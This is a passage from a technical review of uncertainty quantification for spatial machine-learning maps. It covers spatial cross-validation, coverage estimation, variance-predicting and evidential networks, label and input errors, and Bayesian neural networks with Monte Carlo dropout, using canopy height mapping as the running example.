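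Wadoux and colleagues also reject the idea that test points must be independent of training points. Some test locations picked at random from the map will be near training points, because parts of the map are, and an average over the map should include them. They see spatial cross-validation as having two conflicting aims, because moving test points far enough from the training points to make them independent also forces the model to extrapolate.

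Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides estimating different things. Pohjankukka and colleagues estimate how well a model predicts when the nearest measurement is a given distance away, which matters to a harvester driver heading into unsurveyed forest. Wadoux and colleagues want the average error over one particular map. Li, Arundel and colleagues (2024), in *GeoAI for Science and the Science of GeoAI*, make the same distinction, with random cross-validation for predictions in the same area and spatial cross-validation for new areas. Wadoux and colleagues are right to criticize studies that use spatial cross-validation and then report the result as the accuracy of a map.

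Wadoux and colleagues' own experiment shows that random cross-validation fails on clustered data, so their paper does not justify using it there. Yet Linnenbrink and colleagues report that other researchers have cited the paper to justify choosing random folds. A map with large gaps between clusters of samples also can't be treated simply as one area, because predicting in the middle of a gap is much like predicting in a new region. The only remedy Wadoux and colleagues offer for clustered data is a probability sample, which many mapmakers cannot afford.

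### Matching the test to the map

Wadoux and his co-authors later tried to fill this gap in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022), and others developed nearest-neighbour distance matching. This method computes the distance from every map pixel to its nearest training point, then chooses the folds so that the distances from test points to their nearest training points have a similar distribution. The folds are almost random when the samples are spread evenly and more like blocks when they are clustered. The aim is to make predicting the test points as hard as predicting the rest of the map, whether or not the test points are independent of the training points.

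Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with this method and four sampling designs. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for random, unevenly spread and clustered samples. In the fourth design, all the training points were in one part of the area and the model had to predict another. Every form of cross-validation, including spatial blocks, was too optimistic in this case. The new region had conditions that the training data lacked, and no way of splitting the training data can test a model on those. Spatial cross-validation is still the better choice for a new region, but its estimate is likely to be too optimistic. Estimates improved when the researchers used a method called the area of applicability to leave out places too unlike the training data.

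Test points can differ from the map in conditions as well as distance. Brenning and Suesse simulated a landscape where the variance of the noise rose fourfold from west to east and more of the samples lay toward one end. Distance matching did not remove the bias, because test points at the right distances still had the wrong mix of conditions. Their method instead weights each held-out error so that the weighted test points match the map in both distance and conditions such as elevation or population density. Combining these weights with dead zones of varying size, which supply test cases at many distances, made the estimates nearly unbiased in all the designs they tried.

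For the German air-quality stations, weighting reduced the estimated RMSE by about 15 to 35%. Ordinary cross-validation, whether random or spatial, seems to have overestimated the error because most of the test stations were in cities, where the errors of a simple linear model had three times the variance of those in the countryside. Nobody has measured NO₂ everywhere in Germany, so the evidence for the lower RMSE is indirect. The weights were also very unequal, so the 503 stations were equivalent to only about 63 equally weighted ones.

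*Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings* (Burt, Shen and Broderick, 2024) proposes a minimum requirement for any validation method: as test points fill the area more densely, the estimated error should converge to the true average error at the locations of interest. A plain average over held-out points fails because it doesn't depend on which locations are of interest. Using only the nearest test point to each location of interest also fails, because if the only location of interest is one town, the estimate is a single noisy error, however many test points there are.

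Their solution is to average over the k nearest test points and let the data set k. A larger k brings in points from farther away, where the error may differ, while a smaller k leaves more noise. They prove that, with a chosen high probability, the estimate is wrong by at most

L ρ + β ‖w‖

Here ρ is the largest distance from any location of interest to its k-th nearest test point, and L limits how fast the expected error can change with distance. The second term measures noise. In it, ‖w‖ is large if a few test points carry most of the weight, and β depends on the largest possible error and the chosen probability. They choose the k that minimizes the sum. Since L is usually unknown, they set it to 1 when choosing k and show that the estimate still converges.

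In one experiment, researchers trained a model of flat prices on sales outside London, then estimated its error inside London using a test set with sales from both areas. The plain average clearly underestimated the error, while the nearest-neighbour estimates were about right. For wind speed at Chicago's O'Hare airport, the new adaptive method did well, but the plain average and the single nearest neighbour did badly. For air temperature in five American cities, the plain average did slightly better than the adaptive method.

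The theory assumes that errors have an upper limit, that the expected error changes smoothly over space, and that the noise is independent from one observation to the next. Coverage meets the first condition exactly, because a label is either inside its interval (0) or outside (1). The second is more doubtful, because when there is little measurement noise, a label can be almost certain to fall inside its interval at one location and almost certain to fall outside it a short distance away. The independence assumption would fail for GEDI labels whose errors are shared along a track. Burt and colleagues also say that predictions far from any data need separate treatment.

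These comparisons used RMSE and similar errors, not coverage. Coverage is also an average over locations, so the same reasoning applies, but the size of the bias may be quite different. If 90% intervals widen by the right amount wherever prediction is harder, their coverage will be about 90% with random folds, blocks or matched distances. Running several of these tests therefore helps check whether the intervals widen correctly. If coverage drops from 90% with random folds to 75% with blocks, they do not widen enough away from the data.

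### How precise a coverage figure is

A coverage figure from a finite test set is itself uncertain. With n independent test points and a true coverage of c, its standard error is

√(c(1 − c)/n)

At 90% coverage and 200 independent points, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. If the points instead come in 20 tight clusters, and the intervals nearly always cover either all the points in a cluster or none of them, the 200 points are worth about 20 independent ones and the standard error is 6.7 percentage points. Suppose the test finds coverage of 80%. The shortfall is almost five standard errors if the points are independent, which is strong evidence against the intervals, but only one and a half if they are clustered, which could easily be chance.

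This does not contradict Wadoux and colleagues. For 200 test locations drawn independently from across the whole map, the standard error is still 2.1 points, however similar nearby errors are, because the target is the coverage of this one map. The estimate is less precise when the test points are clustered. It is also less precise when the target is how the method would perform on other maps, since a map with a few large patches of error provides only a few independent cases. Unequal weights also reduce precision. With 503 equally weighted stations, the standard error at 90% coverage would be 1.3 points, but the unequal weights leave the equivalent of 63 stations, which raises it to 3.8.

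A simple remedy for clustered test data is to resample whole clusters. Schrödter and colleagues' canopy height test set has 250 image patches, so one would draw 250 patches with replacement, compute the coverage, and repeat this many times to see how much the coverage varies. In the worst case, where the labels in each patch fall either all inside or all outside their prediction intervals, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points. The overall coverage of 88% would then be compatible with a true coverage of 90%, despite the 49,000 labels.

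### Local coverage and clustered misses

Intervals can fail in some places even when average coverage is precisely estimated over the right locations. *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning*, on the blog Thinking in spatial patterns, recommends looking at maps of residuals and the spatial pattern of errors alongside any global number. The easiest way to start is to split the test points into groups and check coverage in each. *Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for Random Forest-based digital soil mapping* (Hints, Aunap and colleagues, 2026) did this for five methods of making 90% intervals for soil organic carbon in Estonia, with 1,004 samples. Overall coverage was between 90% and 94% for all five, but the method with exactly 90% overall had 88% in forest and 100% in wetland.

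However, only 35 samples came from wetlands. Coverage there ranged from 89% to 100% across the five methods, so between 31 and 35 samples fell inside their intervals. With a standard error of about 5 percentage points, this is poor evidence that any method is better than another in wetlands. Good coverage in each group also doesn't guarantee useful intervals. One method gave all locations with the same land use intervals of the same width, and these covered 90 to 93% of samples in each land use. On arable land, its intervals were on average 32 percentage points of carbon wide, compared with 13 for the standard method at the same coverage.

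It also helps to check whether errors are larger where intervals are wider. *Interpreting and evaluating digital soil mapping prediction uncertainties* (Lilburne, Heuvelink and Helfenstein, 2023) found that errors tended to be larger there, more clearly in the Netherlands than in New Zealand.

A map of local coverage needs no predefined groups. For each location, it shows the share of the nearest test points, perhaps 50, that fall inside their intervals. Closer points can be given more weight. As with Burt and colleagues' k, using more points makes the figure steadier but mixes in conditions from farther away. Readers can easily mistake noise for a pattern in such a map. With 50 independent points and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so local values from about 82% to 98% could arise by chance, and dependence between the points widens that range.

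A formal test asks whether misses are closer together than chance would put them. Let mᵢ be 1 if label i is a miss and 0 if it is a hit, let m̄ be the share of misses, and let wᵢⱼ be 1 for pairs of neighbours and 0 otherwise. Moran's I, a common measure of spatial dependence, is then

I = (n / Σ wᵢⱼ) × Σ wᵢⱼ (mᵢ − m̄)(mⱼ − m̄) / Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²

Moran's I is near 0 if misses are scattered at random and positive if they cluster. If 10% of test locations are misses, both locations should be misses in about 1% of neighbouring pairs by chance. If both are misses in 5% of pairs, I is about 0.44. To judge how unusual that is, researchers shuffle the hits and misses among the test locations a thousand times, recompute I each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed value.

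Misses can cluster because the intervals are too narrow in some regions, or because neighbouring errors are alike, so labels near a miss tend to miss too. Even a perfectly specified kriging model, whose intervals are the right width, will produce clusters of the second kind. If the model predicts how errors at different places vary together, one can simulate many sets of test labels from it and check whether their misses cluster as much as the real ones. Otherwise, labels from another year can help distinguish the two causes. If the intervals are too narrow in one region, misses will tend to cluster there again, while clusters caused by passing conditions, such as the weather in one season's images, should appear elsewhere.

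## Networks that predict a distribution, and errors in labels and inputs

A single error figure for a whole map is too large for wheat fields and too small for forests. The simplest fix is to give the network a second output, so that it predicts both a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each pixel. Training then treats each label as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance.

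### The loss for a mean and a variance

Squared error is an implicit Gaussian likelihood with a fixed variance. If the variance may change with the input, the negative log-likelihood of one label is, apart from a constant,

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

The second term divides the squared residual by the predicted variance, so a large residual adds little to the loss where the network predicted a large variance. The first term grows with the variance, which stops the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. For a residual of 4 m, the loss is 8.0 if σ is 1 m, 1.9 if σ is 4 m and 2.8 if σ is 16 m. Over many pixels with the same inputs, the variance that minimizes the loss is the average squared residual. The network can therefore learn from ordinary height labels how noisy each kind of pixel is.

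The Gaussian shape is still an assumption. For the 30 m and 45 m stands that look the same in optical images, the best Gaussian has a mean of 37.5 m and a standard deviation of 7.5 m. Its 90% interval, 25.2 to 49.8 m, contains both heights, but no stand has its most probable height. Sialelli and colleagues mention more flexible outputs, such as a mixture of Gaussians or, for variables like biomass, distributions with a skewness parameter.

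### When hard points look like noise

Training with this loss has a known problem: the network can treat hard points as noise instead of learning to fit them. Each training step moves μ(x) in proportion to (y − μ(x)) / σ²(x). Under squared error, a label that the network misses by 10 m has ten times the influence of one it misses by 1 m. Under this loss, if the predicted variances have adapted to the squared residuals, the influences are 10/100 = 0.1 and 1/1 = 1, so the label missed by 1 m has ten times the influence of the one missed by 10 m.

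*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) showed this with a sine wave and almost no noise. A network trained on squared error fitted the wave within 100,000 updates, but one trained with the Gaussian loss still fitted it poorly after 10 million. The second network first fitted roughly a straight line and predicted a variance large enough to cover the waves. It then fitted part of the curve, the variance there shrank, and the remaining points had less and less influence on training. In another task, predicting how a sliding object moves, the neglected points were the most important ones.

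On a canopy height map, tall forest seems most at risk, because its labels are rare and optical images saturate there. A network could predict heights that are too low, with a large variance. Its intervals might have good coverage even though it could have learned more accurate heights.

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each label's loss by σ^(2β), treating this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 the mean trains as it would under squared error. They recommend starting at 0.5. For the sliding object, this reduced the RMSE from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as squared error (0.0068). In the experiment most like canopy height mapping, which estimated the distance to every pixel in photographs of rooms, the RMSE fell only from 0.385 to 0.379. The average log-likelihood worsened from −4.52 to −7.50, so the predicted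 distributions were worse overall.

In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) generally did not see this problem when they trained networks long enough for the predicted mean to converge. Their main concern is overfitting. A large network can fit its training labels exactly, including the noise, and once a residual is zero, shrinking the predicted variance toward zero keeps lowering the loss. Many existing methods did well in their experiments, but only after the variances were rescaled using held-out data.

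One proposal is to train an ordinary network, freeze it, and then fit the variance output to its residuals on held-out data. This leaves the mean predictions unchanged. The variance output also draws on the network's intermediate layers, because the last layer may have lost information that matters only for the variance. For example, the number of clear satellite images might affect how widely heights scatter without affecting their average. On most of the properties in a standard dataset of molecules, this method gave a better likelihood than training the mean and variance together.

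GEDI shots on the same track share errors, so held-out shots that lie between training shots may have misleadingly small residuals. For a map, holding out whole image patches or regions is safer.

### Quantiles and class probabilities

A network can also predict the ends of an interval directly. For an output q that should be the τ quantile, the pinball loss is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise

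With τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for a label 1 m above q and 0.05 for a label 1 m below. The average loss is lowest when 5% of labels lie above q. Outputs for τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 therefore form a 90% interval without any assumption about the distribution's shape. For the two indistinguishable stands, the interval would be 30 to 45 m, well inside the Gaussian one. Schrödter and colleagues' canopy height network uses this method. Sialelli and colleagues point out that such intervals are not guaranteed to be calibrated on new data, though conformal prediction can adjust their widths afterwards. The lower quantile can also exceed the upper one unless the network's design prevents it.

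A classifier with a softmax output already predicts a distribution. He and Jiang measure data uncertainty by its entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by one number fitted on held-out labels. But a network may give a pixel a 50% probability of being forest either because half of all such pixels are forest or because the training data had very few pixels like it, and the softmax output doesn't distinguish the two cases.

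### Evidential networks

A single evidential network is meant to separate the two cases. It outputs a distribution over possible probabilities of forest instead of one probability. With two classes, this is usually a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.025. The wider distribution is supposed to mean that there is little evidence for the prediction, and the narrower one that there is a lot. For regression, the network outputs four numbers that define a distribution over means and variances.

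Training on labels does little to make this width correct. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, distinguish two kinds of loss. The first kind averages over the possible probabilities and then scores the result. It depends only on the mean, so Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) have the same loss. The second kind scores each possible probability and then averages the scores. If half the labels are forest, the average log loss is 0.833 for Beta(2, 2) and 0.694 for Beta(200, 200). The narrower distribution has the lower loss regardless of the number of labels, and the loss is lowest when the width is zero.

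In practice, designers add a penalty to keep the distribution from collapsing, so its width depends on how strong they make the penalty. Jürgens and colleagues define model uncertainty by how much predictions would vary across training sets, and they conclude that evidential outputs do not represent it faithfully.

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reports errors in some proofs in the first theoretical critique of evidential networks. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) offer a more modest defence in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, calling the regression version a heuristic rather than an exact measurement. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential training on that understanding, with an entropy penalty and early stopping to prevent collapse. A heuristic may be good enough for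 ranking pixels from familiar to unfamiliar, but it is not good enough for a 90% interval.

Estimates of data uncertainty can also be poor. In *DeepUQ*, Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) added known amounts of noise to simple simulated data and compared evidential networks with groups of ten mean-and-variance networks. They counted an experiment as calibrated if the true noise level was within one standard deviation of the average predicted level. The groups passed in 7 of 12 experiments and the evidential networks in 2. The test is harsh on a network whose predictions are all nearly the same but slightly off. Both methods predicted more noise when there was more.

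### Errors in labels

People who label images sometimes disagree. In the satellite dataset So2Sat LCZ42, ten experts voted on the type of urban or natural surface in each image. The usual training label is the class with the most votes. If seven of the ten experts choose "open low-rise" for every image of a certain kind, a network trained on that label learns a probability near 1 for the class, while a network trained on the vote shares learns a probability near 0.7.

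*Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (2022) tested this on the So2Sat images. Training on vote shares almost halved the expected calibration error in most experiments. Temperature scaling and similar corrections performed about as well, but they needed extra data for tuning. Vote shares are therefore most useful when a team has the votes but few extra labels for tuning.

How to interpret the votes depends on whether a correct label exists. *How Certain are Uncertainty Estimates?* (2024) treats disagreement among the So2Sat experts as ambiguity in the classes, which more experts would measure better but not remove. *LandCoverNet* (2020), a global land cover dataset, treats it as human error. Three annotators labelled each pixel, and the team weighted the annotators by their accuracy on about 540 tasks that an expert had also labelled. The resulting probability measures how sure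 one can be of the true class, assuming the expert was right.

For canopy height, the more serious label error is in position. *High-resolution canopy height map in the Landes forest (France)* (2022) calculates that a 10 m uncertainty in position widens the area a GEDI reading might describe from a circle 25 m across to one 45 m across, more than tripling its area. The team treated this as random noise that would average out over many labels. That is reasonable in the Landes, but they warn that the noise can be greater in more complex forests. *Super-resolved digital terrain models for GEDI geolocation correction* (2026) cites simulations of how much position error changes the measured height. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the simulated heights) was 0.02 m for some footprints and 17.98 m for others, and was largest in patchy canopy and at forest edges.

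A variance output can learn much of this pattern because edges and gaps are visible in the images, but the variance it learns is that of the labels, including their errors. Suppose that true heights vary with a variance of 12 m² among pixels with the same inputs, and that independent label errors add 4 m². The network learns a variance of 16 m² and a 90% interval of ±6.6 m, whereas ±5.7 m would be enough for the true height. If the error variance sᵢ² of each label is known, σ²(x) can be replaced with σ²(x) + sᵢ² in the loss, so that σ²(x) describes only the remaining variation.

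A predicted variance does not account for errors that all have the same sign. If GEDI overestimates height on steep slopes by 5 m, the network learns to do the same, and the error does not appear in the residuals. Such errors are better corrected before training where possible. For example, *Global canopy height regression and uncertainty estimation from GEDI LIDAR waveforms* (2021) reports that tracks from GEDI's first data release were displaced by 19.7 m on average. The team shifted each track to match airborne laser data. Pauls and colleagues could not do this globally, so during training their loss uses whichever of nine positions fits best. A variance output trained with this loss would probably be too small, because choosing the best fit makes the residuals smaller than the actual errors.

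### Errors in inputs

Input errors also contribute to the residuals, so a network that predicts a variance can account for these errors without anyone measuring them. It accounts for them correctly only if they have the same distribution in new data as in the training data.

Let y = 2x + e, where x has variance 4 and e has variance 1. The model does not receive x itself, only a measured value z = x + u, where the error u has variance 1. All three variables are Gaussian with mean zero and independent of each other. The variance of z is 4 + 1 = 5 and its covariance with y is 2 × 4 = 8, so the best-fitting slope is 8/5 = 1.6. This is less than 2 because a high z is partly a high x and partly a positive error, and only the high x raises y. The residual is

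y − 1.6z = 0.4x + e − 1.6u

and its variance is 0.16 × 4 + 1 + 2.56 × 1 = 4.2. A variance output would learn this value, and the 90% interval would be the prediction plus or minus 1.645 × √4.2 = 3.37. Its coverage in this region is 90%, as intended.

In another region, the relationship between x and y might be the same but u might have variance 4, for example because cloud leaves fewer clear images for each pixel. The variance of the same model's prediction error would then be 0.16 × 4 + 1 + 2.56 × 4 = 11.9, but its interval would still be ±3.37. This is only 0.98 standard deviations, so the interval would cover about 67% of the true values.

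Coverage falls from 74% where z is at its mean to 49% where z is two standard deviations away, because the best slope in the new region is 8/8 = 1 and the model still uses 1.6. A model trained in the new region would have a residual variance of 9 and correct intervals of ±4.9. If the new region had no input error, the original intervals would be too wide, with about 99% coverage.

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, found the same thing in simulations of medical models that predict the probability of an outcome. They used the calibration slope, which is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 when predicted probabilities are too extreme. The slope was 1.0 when measurements contained errors but were equally precise in the old and new settings. The median slope was 0.38 when measurements were less precise in the new setting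 and 3.1 when they were more precise.

Constant input error can harm a neural network too. In Nevin and colleagues' experiments, both methods were least accurate when the noise was in the pixels of an image, even though the noise level was the same in training and testing. A partial remedy is to give the network another input that indicates the size of the error, such as the number of clear images used for each pixel. The network could then learn to widen its intervals where there are few clear images, provided that the training data include such places.

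### Running the analysis on many versions of the data

Goodchild asks whether analysis should begin with a collection of alternative datasets, each a possible true state of the world consistent with the known uncertainties. Geographers have done this for simpler analyses. He describes an animation of sea-level rise in Boston Harbor in which every frame used a different possible topography, with realistic errors and spatial dependence.

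To apply the idea to a network, one first describes the errors in each input layer as Heuvelink does, including how errors at different locations are correlated. A computer then draws, say, 100 possible versions of the true layers, and the network makes a map from each. The spread of the 100 values at a pixel shows how much the input errors affect the prediction there. If a separate network is trained on each version, the spread also includes the effect of the errors on what the networks learned. Labels can vary in the same way, so one version might shift a whole GEDI track 8 m east and another 5 m north.

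Adding simulated errors to the measured values is a mistake because those values already contain errors. In the example above, a second error of variance 1 would lower the fitted slope from 1.6 to 8/6 = 1.33. The correct method is to draw possible values of x given the measured z. In the first region these have a mean of 0.8z and a variance of 0.8, and in the second a mean of 0.5z and a variance of 2. Putting them through the true relationship, y = 2x + e, gives the correct variances for y given z, which are 4 × 0.8 + 1 = 4.2 in the first region and 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 in the second.

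Learning the true relationship is harder, because the draws used for training must depend on the labels as well as on z. Training on draws that depend only on z gives a slope of 1.6 again.

Martin and Elster built a neural network on this principle in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* (2021). For each training example, they drew several possible true inputs around the measured one and averaged the likelihood of the label over them. To make a prediction, they again drew many inputs, together with many sets of weights. The variance of the predictions splits into model uncertainty, which comes from the weights, and data uncertainty, which comes from the inputs. They tested the method on two simulated and two real datasets.

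They could not learn the size of the input error from the data, because training often drove the estimate to zero, so they fixed the ratio of input noise to output noise in advance. In simulations with input noise of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10, they set the ratio to 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. As the ratio rose, the model attributed more of the uncertainty to the input and less to the output. The split therefore depends on a number that the user must supply. They also centred their draws on the measured value, which treats all true values as equally probable beforehand. In the second region of the example, this would give a variance of 17 instead of 9, and intervals 37% wider than necessary.

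Martin and Elster assume that input errors are independent of each other, so their method does not yet match Goodchild's. Dependence between errors can make a very large difference. In Nevin and colleagues' image experiments, the quantity to predict was the sum of 32 by 32 = 1,024 pixel values. If each pixel has an independent error of standard deviation σ, the error of the sum has standard deviation √1024 × σ = 32σ. If all the pixels shared one error, it would be 1,024σ. The effect is reversed for differences between neighbouring pixels, such as slopes, because a shared error cancels. A network that reads image patches can use both sums and differences, so nobody can tell in advance whether a wrong assumption about dependence will raise or lower its estimated uncertainty.

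The method therefore requires knowing the size and spatial dependence of errors, and whether two layers share errors because they came from the same source. Goodchild argues that datasets should come with this kind of history. Poor knowledge of input errors and the amount of computation required already discourage mapmakers from perturbing their inputs, and both are obstacles here too. Testing only a sample of regions would require less computation and could still show where input errors matter most.

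### Predicted variance where there are no labels

Varying the data shows the effect of errors that somebody has described. Neither this method nor a variance output shows the uncertainty that arises when a kind of forest is missing from a network's training data. Sialelli and colleagues call the variance output "blind to epistemic uncertainty".

The network learns to predict the variance, but training compares it with residuals only at labelled pixels. Everywhere else, the predicted variance is an extrapolation. Jordahn and colleagues explain why a regression network has less protection against overconfidence there than a classifier. If a classifier's score changes smoothly, its probabilities must pass through 50% somewhere between two classes, so its prediction is uncertain at that point. But in a regression network with separate outputs for the mean and the variance, both can change smoothly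 while the variance stays small.

Suppose a network trained on forests up to 35 m tall predicts a standard deviation of 4 m for the tallest. Given a saturated optical image of a 60 m tropical forest, which looks much like an image of a 35 m forest, the network may well predict 35 m with the same standard deviation. The true height would then be more than six standard deviations from the prediction. Fitting the variance on held-out labels would not prevent this if those labels came from the same regions as the training data. Detecting the error would require measurements from the tropical forest.

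## Bayesian neural networks

A standard network has a single set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training labels about as well. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead, and the spread of the resulting predictions measures model uncertainty.

### From a prior to a prediction

The method starts with a prior, p(w), which is a distribution over the weights before anyone looks at the labels. A common choice gives every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability density of the training labels D if the weights are w. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the labels:

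p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To predict the height y* of a new pixel with input x*, one averages the predictions of all possible weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w) p(w | D) dw

If the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², the variance of this averaged prediction is the average of σ² over the posterior, which is the data uncertainty, plus the variance of μ over the posterior, which is the model uncertainty.

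A simple example is a model whose only weight is the average height of one forest type. The weight has a prior mean of 20 m and a prior standard deviation of 10 m, and labels vary around it with a standard deviation of 4 m. After n independent labels, the posterior variance of the weight is 1 / (1/10² + n/4²). A 90% interval for a new label is ±17.7 m with no labels, ±7.3 m with four, and ±6.6 m with a thousand. After a thousand labels, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is data uncertainty.

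Most teams train neural networks with weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. With a Gaussian likelihood and a Gaussian prior, the weights that minimise this loss are those at the peak of the posterior. A standard network therefore predicts with only this set of weights, and its predictions do not reflect the rest of the posterior.

Unlike the one-weight posterior, a neural network's posterior has no simple formula. The denominator p(D) is the integral of the likelihood times the prior over every possible combination of weights, and because the network is nonlinear, this integral has no exact solution. Checking every combination numerically is also infeasible. A small network may have 10,000 weights, and trying just two values of each would mean 2^10,000 combinations, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The posterior also has many peaks, because swapping two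 units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged. A layer of 40 units therefore has 40! (about 8 × 10⁴⁷) equivalent arrangements.

### Approximating the posterior

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts q to be as close to the posterior as possible. In practice, training maximises

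E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

where the first term rewards weights that fit the labels and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for moving away from the prior. Each weight now needs a mean and a standard deviation, so, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out, the number of parameters doubles, and both training and prediction take longer.

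The main weakness is the assumption that weights are independent. Suppose two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. A prediction that depends on their sum or their difference then has a standard deviation of 0.62, when it should be 1.95 for the sum and 0.45 for the difference. The intervals can therefore be much too narrow at some pixels and too wide at others. More flexible approximating distributions exist, and *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey, mentions a wind-speed network whose approximating distribution q is a mixture of Gaussians.

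Monte Carlo dropout is much easier to use. Dropout is a common method that reduces overfitting by switching off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also switches units off at random during prediction. It runs the same input through the network perhaps 50 times and uses the variance of the outputs as a measure of model uncertainty. This is a form of variational inference in which sampling from q switches groups of weights on or off. It needs no extra parameters, but 50 runs make prediction take 50 times as long. The 2024 global canopy height map would take 75,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500.

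The width of the resulting intervals depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the user chooses. Suppose that the last layer predicts 20 m by adding 100 contributions aₖ of 0.2 m each. If dropout switches off each contribution with probability p and scales up the others to compensate, the standard deviation of the prediction is

√( p/(1 − p) × Σ aₖ² )

The spread is 0.67 m for p = 0.1 and 2 m for p = 0.5. The formula does not include the number of training labels, so more labels would reduce the spread only if training on them changed the contributions. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared dropout with a Bayesian network and a Gaussian process (the statistical model behind kriging) on a simple regression problem. The three methods' uncertainty estimates differed widely even when data were plentiful.

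The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a covariance equal to the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(w | D) at that point. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the labels determine that weight well and its variance is small. The difficulty is the size of H, which has about 1.1 billion entries for a network with 33,000 weights and 10¹⁶ for one with 100 million. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) lists the usual shortcuts, which approximate H by products of small matrices or by a low-rank matrix. Another shortcut is to apply the method only to the last layer and treat all earlier weights as certain.

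The Laplace approximation relies on the curvature of the posterior around one peak, which can be a poor guide to its shape farther away. When the labels barely constrain a weight, its variance comes almost entirely from the prior. People often tune the prior's width, and *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (2026) does so by trying a range of values on validation data. When the width is tuned this way, the model uncertainty is partly fitted to errors on held-out data.

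Sampling makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the best-known sampling method for neural networks, moves through the space of weights like a ball that is given random pushes and rolls over a landscape whose valleys are the probable weights. If it runs long enough, the weights it records along the way are draws from the true posterior. But each step needs the gradient over the whole dataset, so large problems require a variant that estimates the gradient from small batches, which introduces some error. Successive draws also tend to be similar, and the sampler may never leave the region where it started. Training an ensemble of networks from different random starts is another way to reach different regions.

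### Dropout settings for spatial data

Because dropout is cheap, researchers use it a good deal for spatial prediction, often with settings that they fixed in advance or adjusted by hand. Amouzou and Lee (2026), in *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for settings that work reliably. They varied the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.9, the weight decay from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹, and the multiplier k in the interval

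prediction ± k × standard deviation

from 1 to 10. The usual value of k for a 95% interval is 1.96, or about 2.

One method for tuning Bayesian neural networks treats three settings, the dropout rate, the weight decay and k, as the sides of a box. It trains a network for every pair of dropout rate and weight decay, computes the interval score on held-out locations for every k, and compares it with the score of a Bayesian spatial regression. An algorithm then cuts the box into smaller boxes, discards those that do not improve on the box they came from, and continues with the rest. The result is a range of good settings, because a single best point could be good by luck.

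The data were 100 simulated maps, each with 20,000 locations for training and 5,000 for testing. The maps were of four types, differing in how smooth they were and how far their spatial dependence extended. The network received each location as the values of 25, 135 or 250 spatial basis functions, which are fixed patterns that it can combine into a map. Amouzou and Lee built these functions from the same covariance function that had generated the data, which gave the network an advantage it would not have with a real map.

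They tried three ways of computing the standard deviation. With the dropout variance alone, the best values of k were between 3.8 and 6.1, and the nominal 95% intervals still covered only 90 to 95% of test values. With a second output that predicted the data variance, the best k was between 1.6 and 2.1, and coverage was 95 to 99%. The model with the second output had a better interval score than the spatial regression in 10 of the 12 combinations of map type and number of basis functions, but the regression's coverage was closer to 95% throughout.

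The usual multiplier of 2 would therefore have given poor coverage with dropout alone. For one type of map, multipliers of about 5.2 gave 91% coverage. If the errors were Gaussian, a multiplier of 1.96 would have given roughly 48%. Most of this shortfall arises because dropout estimates only model uncertainty, whereas test values also contain noise. A larger multiplier is a crude substitute for the missing data variance. Reporting the spread of dropout predictions as a prediction interval is a mistake for the same reason.

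The third version added a constant data variance from a formula that is part of the theory of Monte Carlo dropout:

2Nλ / (qℓ²)

Here N is the number of training labels, λ the weight decay, q the share of units kept and ℓ a length scale that the user picks. The formula does not use the residuals. With 20,000 labels, q = 0.9 and ℓ = 1, changing λ from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ raises the supposed noise variance from 0.004 to 0.44. Coverage with this version ranged from 90 to 97%.

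The preferred dropout rates were mostly between 0.10 and 0.15. Since 0.10 was the lowest rate tested, the best rate could be lower still. But when Amouzou and Lee used the CRPS instead of the interval score, the best rates for dropout alone with 135 or 250 basis functions were between 0.35 and 0.55. A dropout rate chosen this way is a tuning parameter, so it is hard to interpret the resulting spread as a measure of what remains unknown given the labels.

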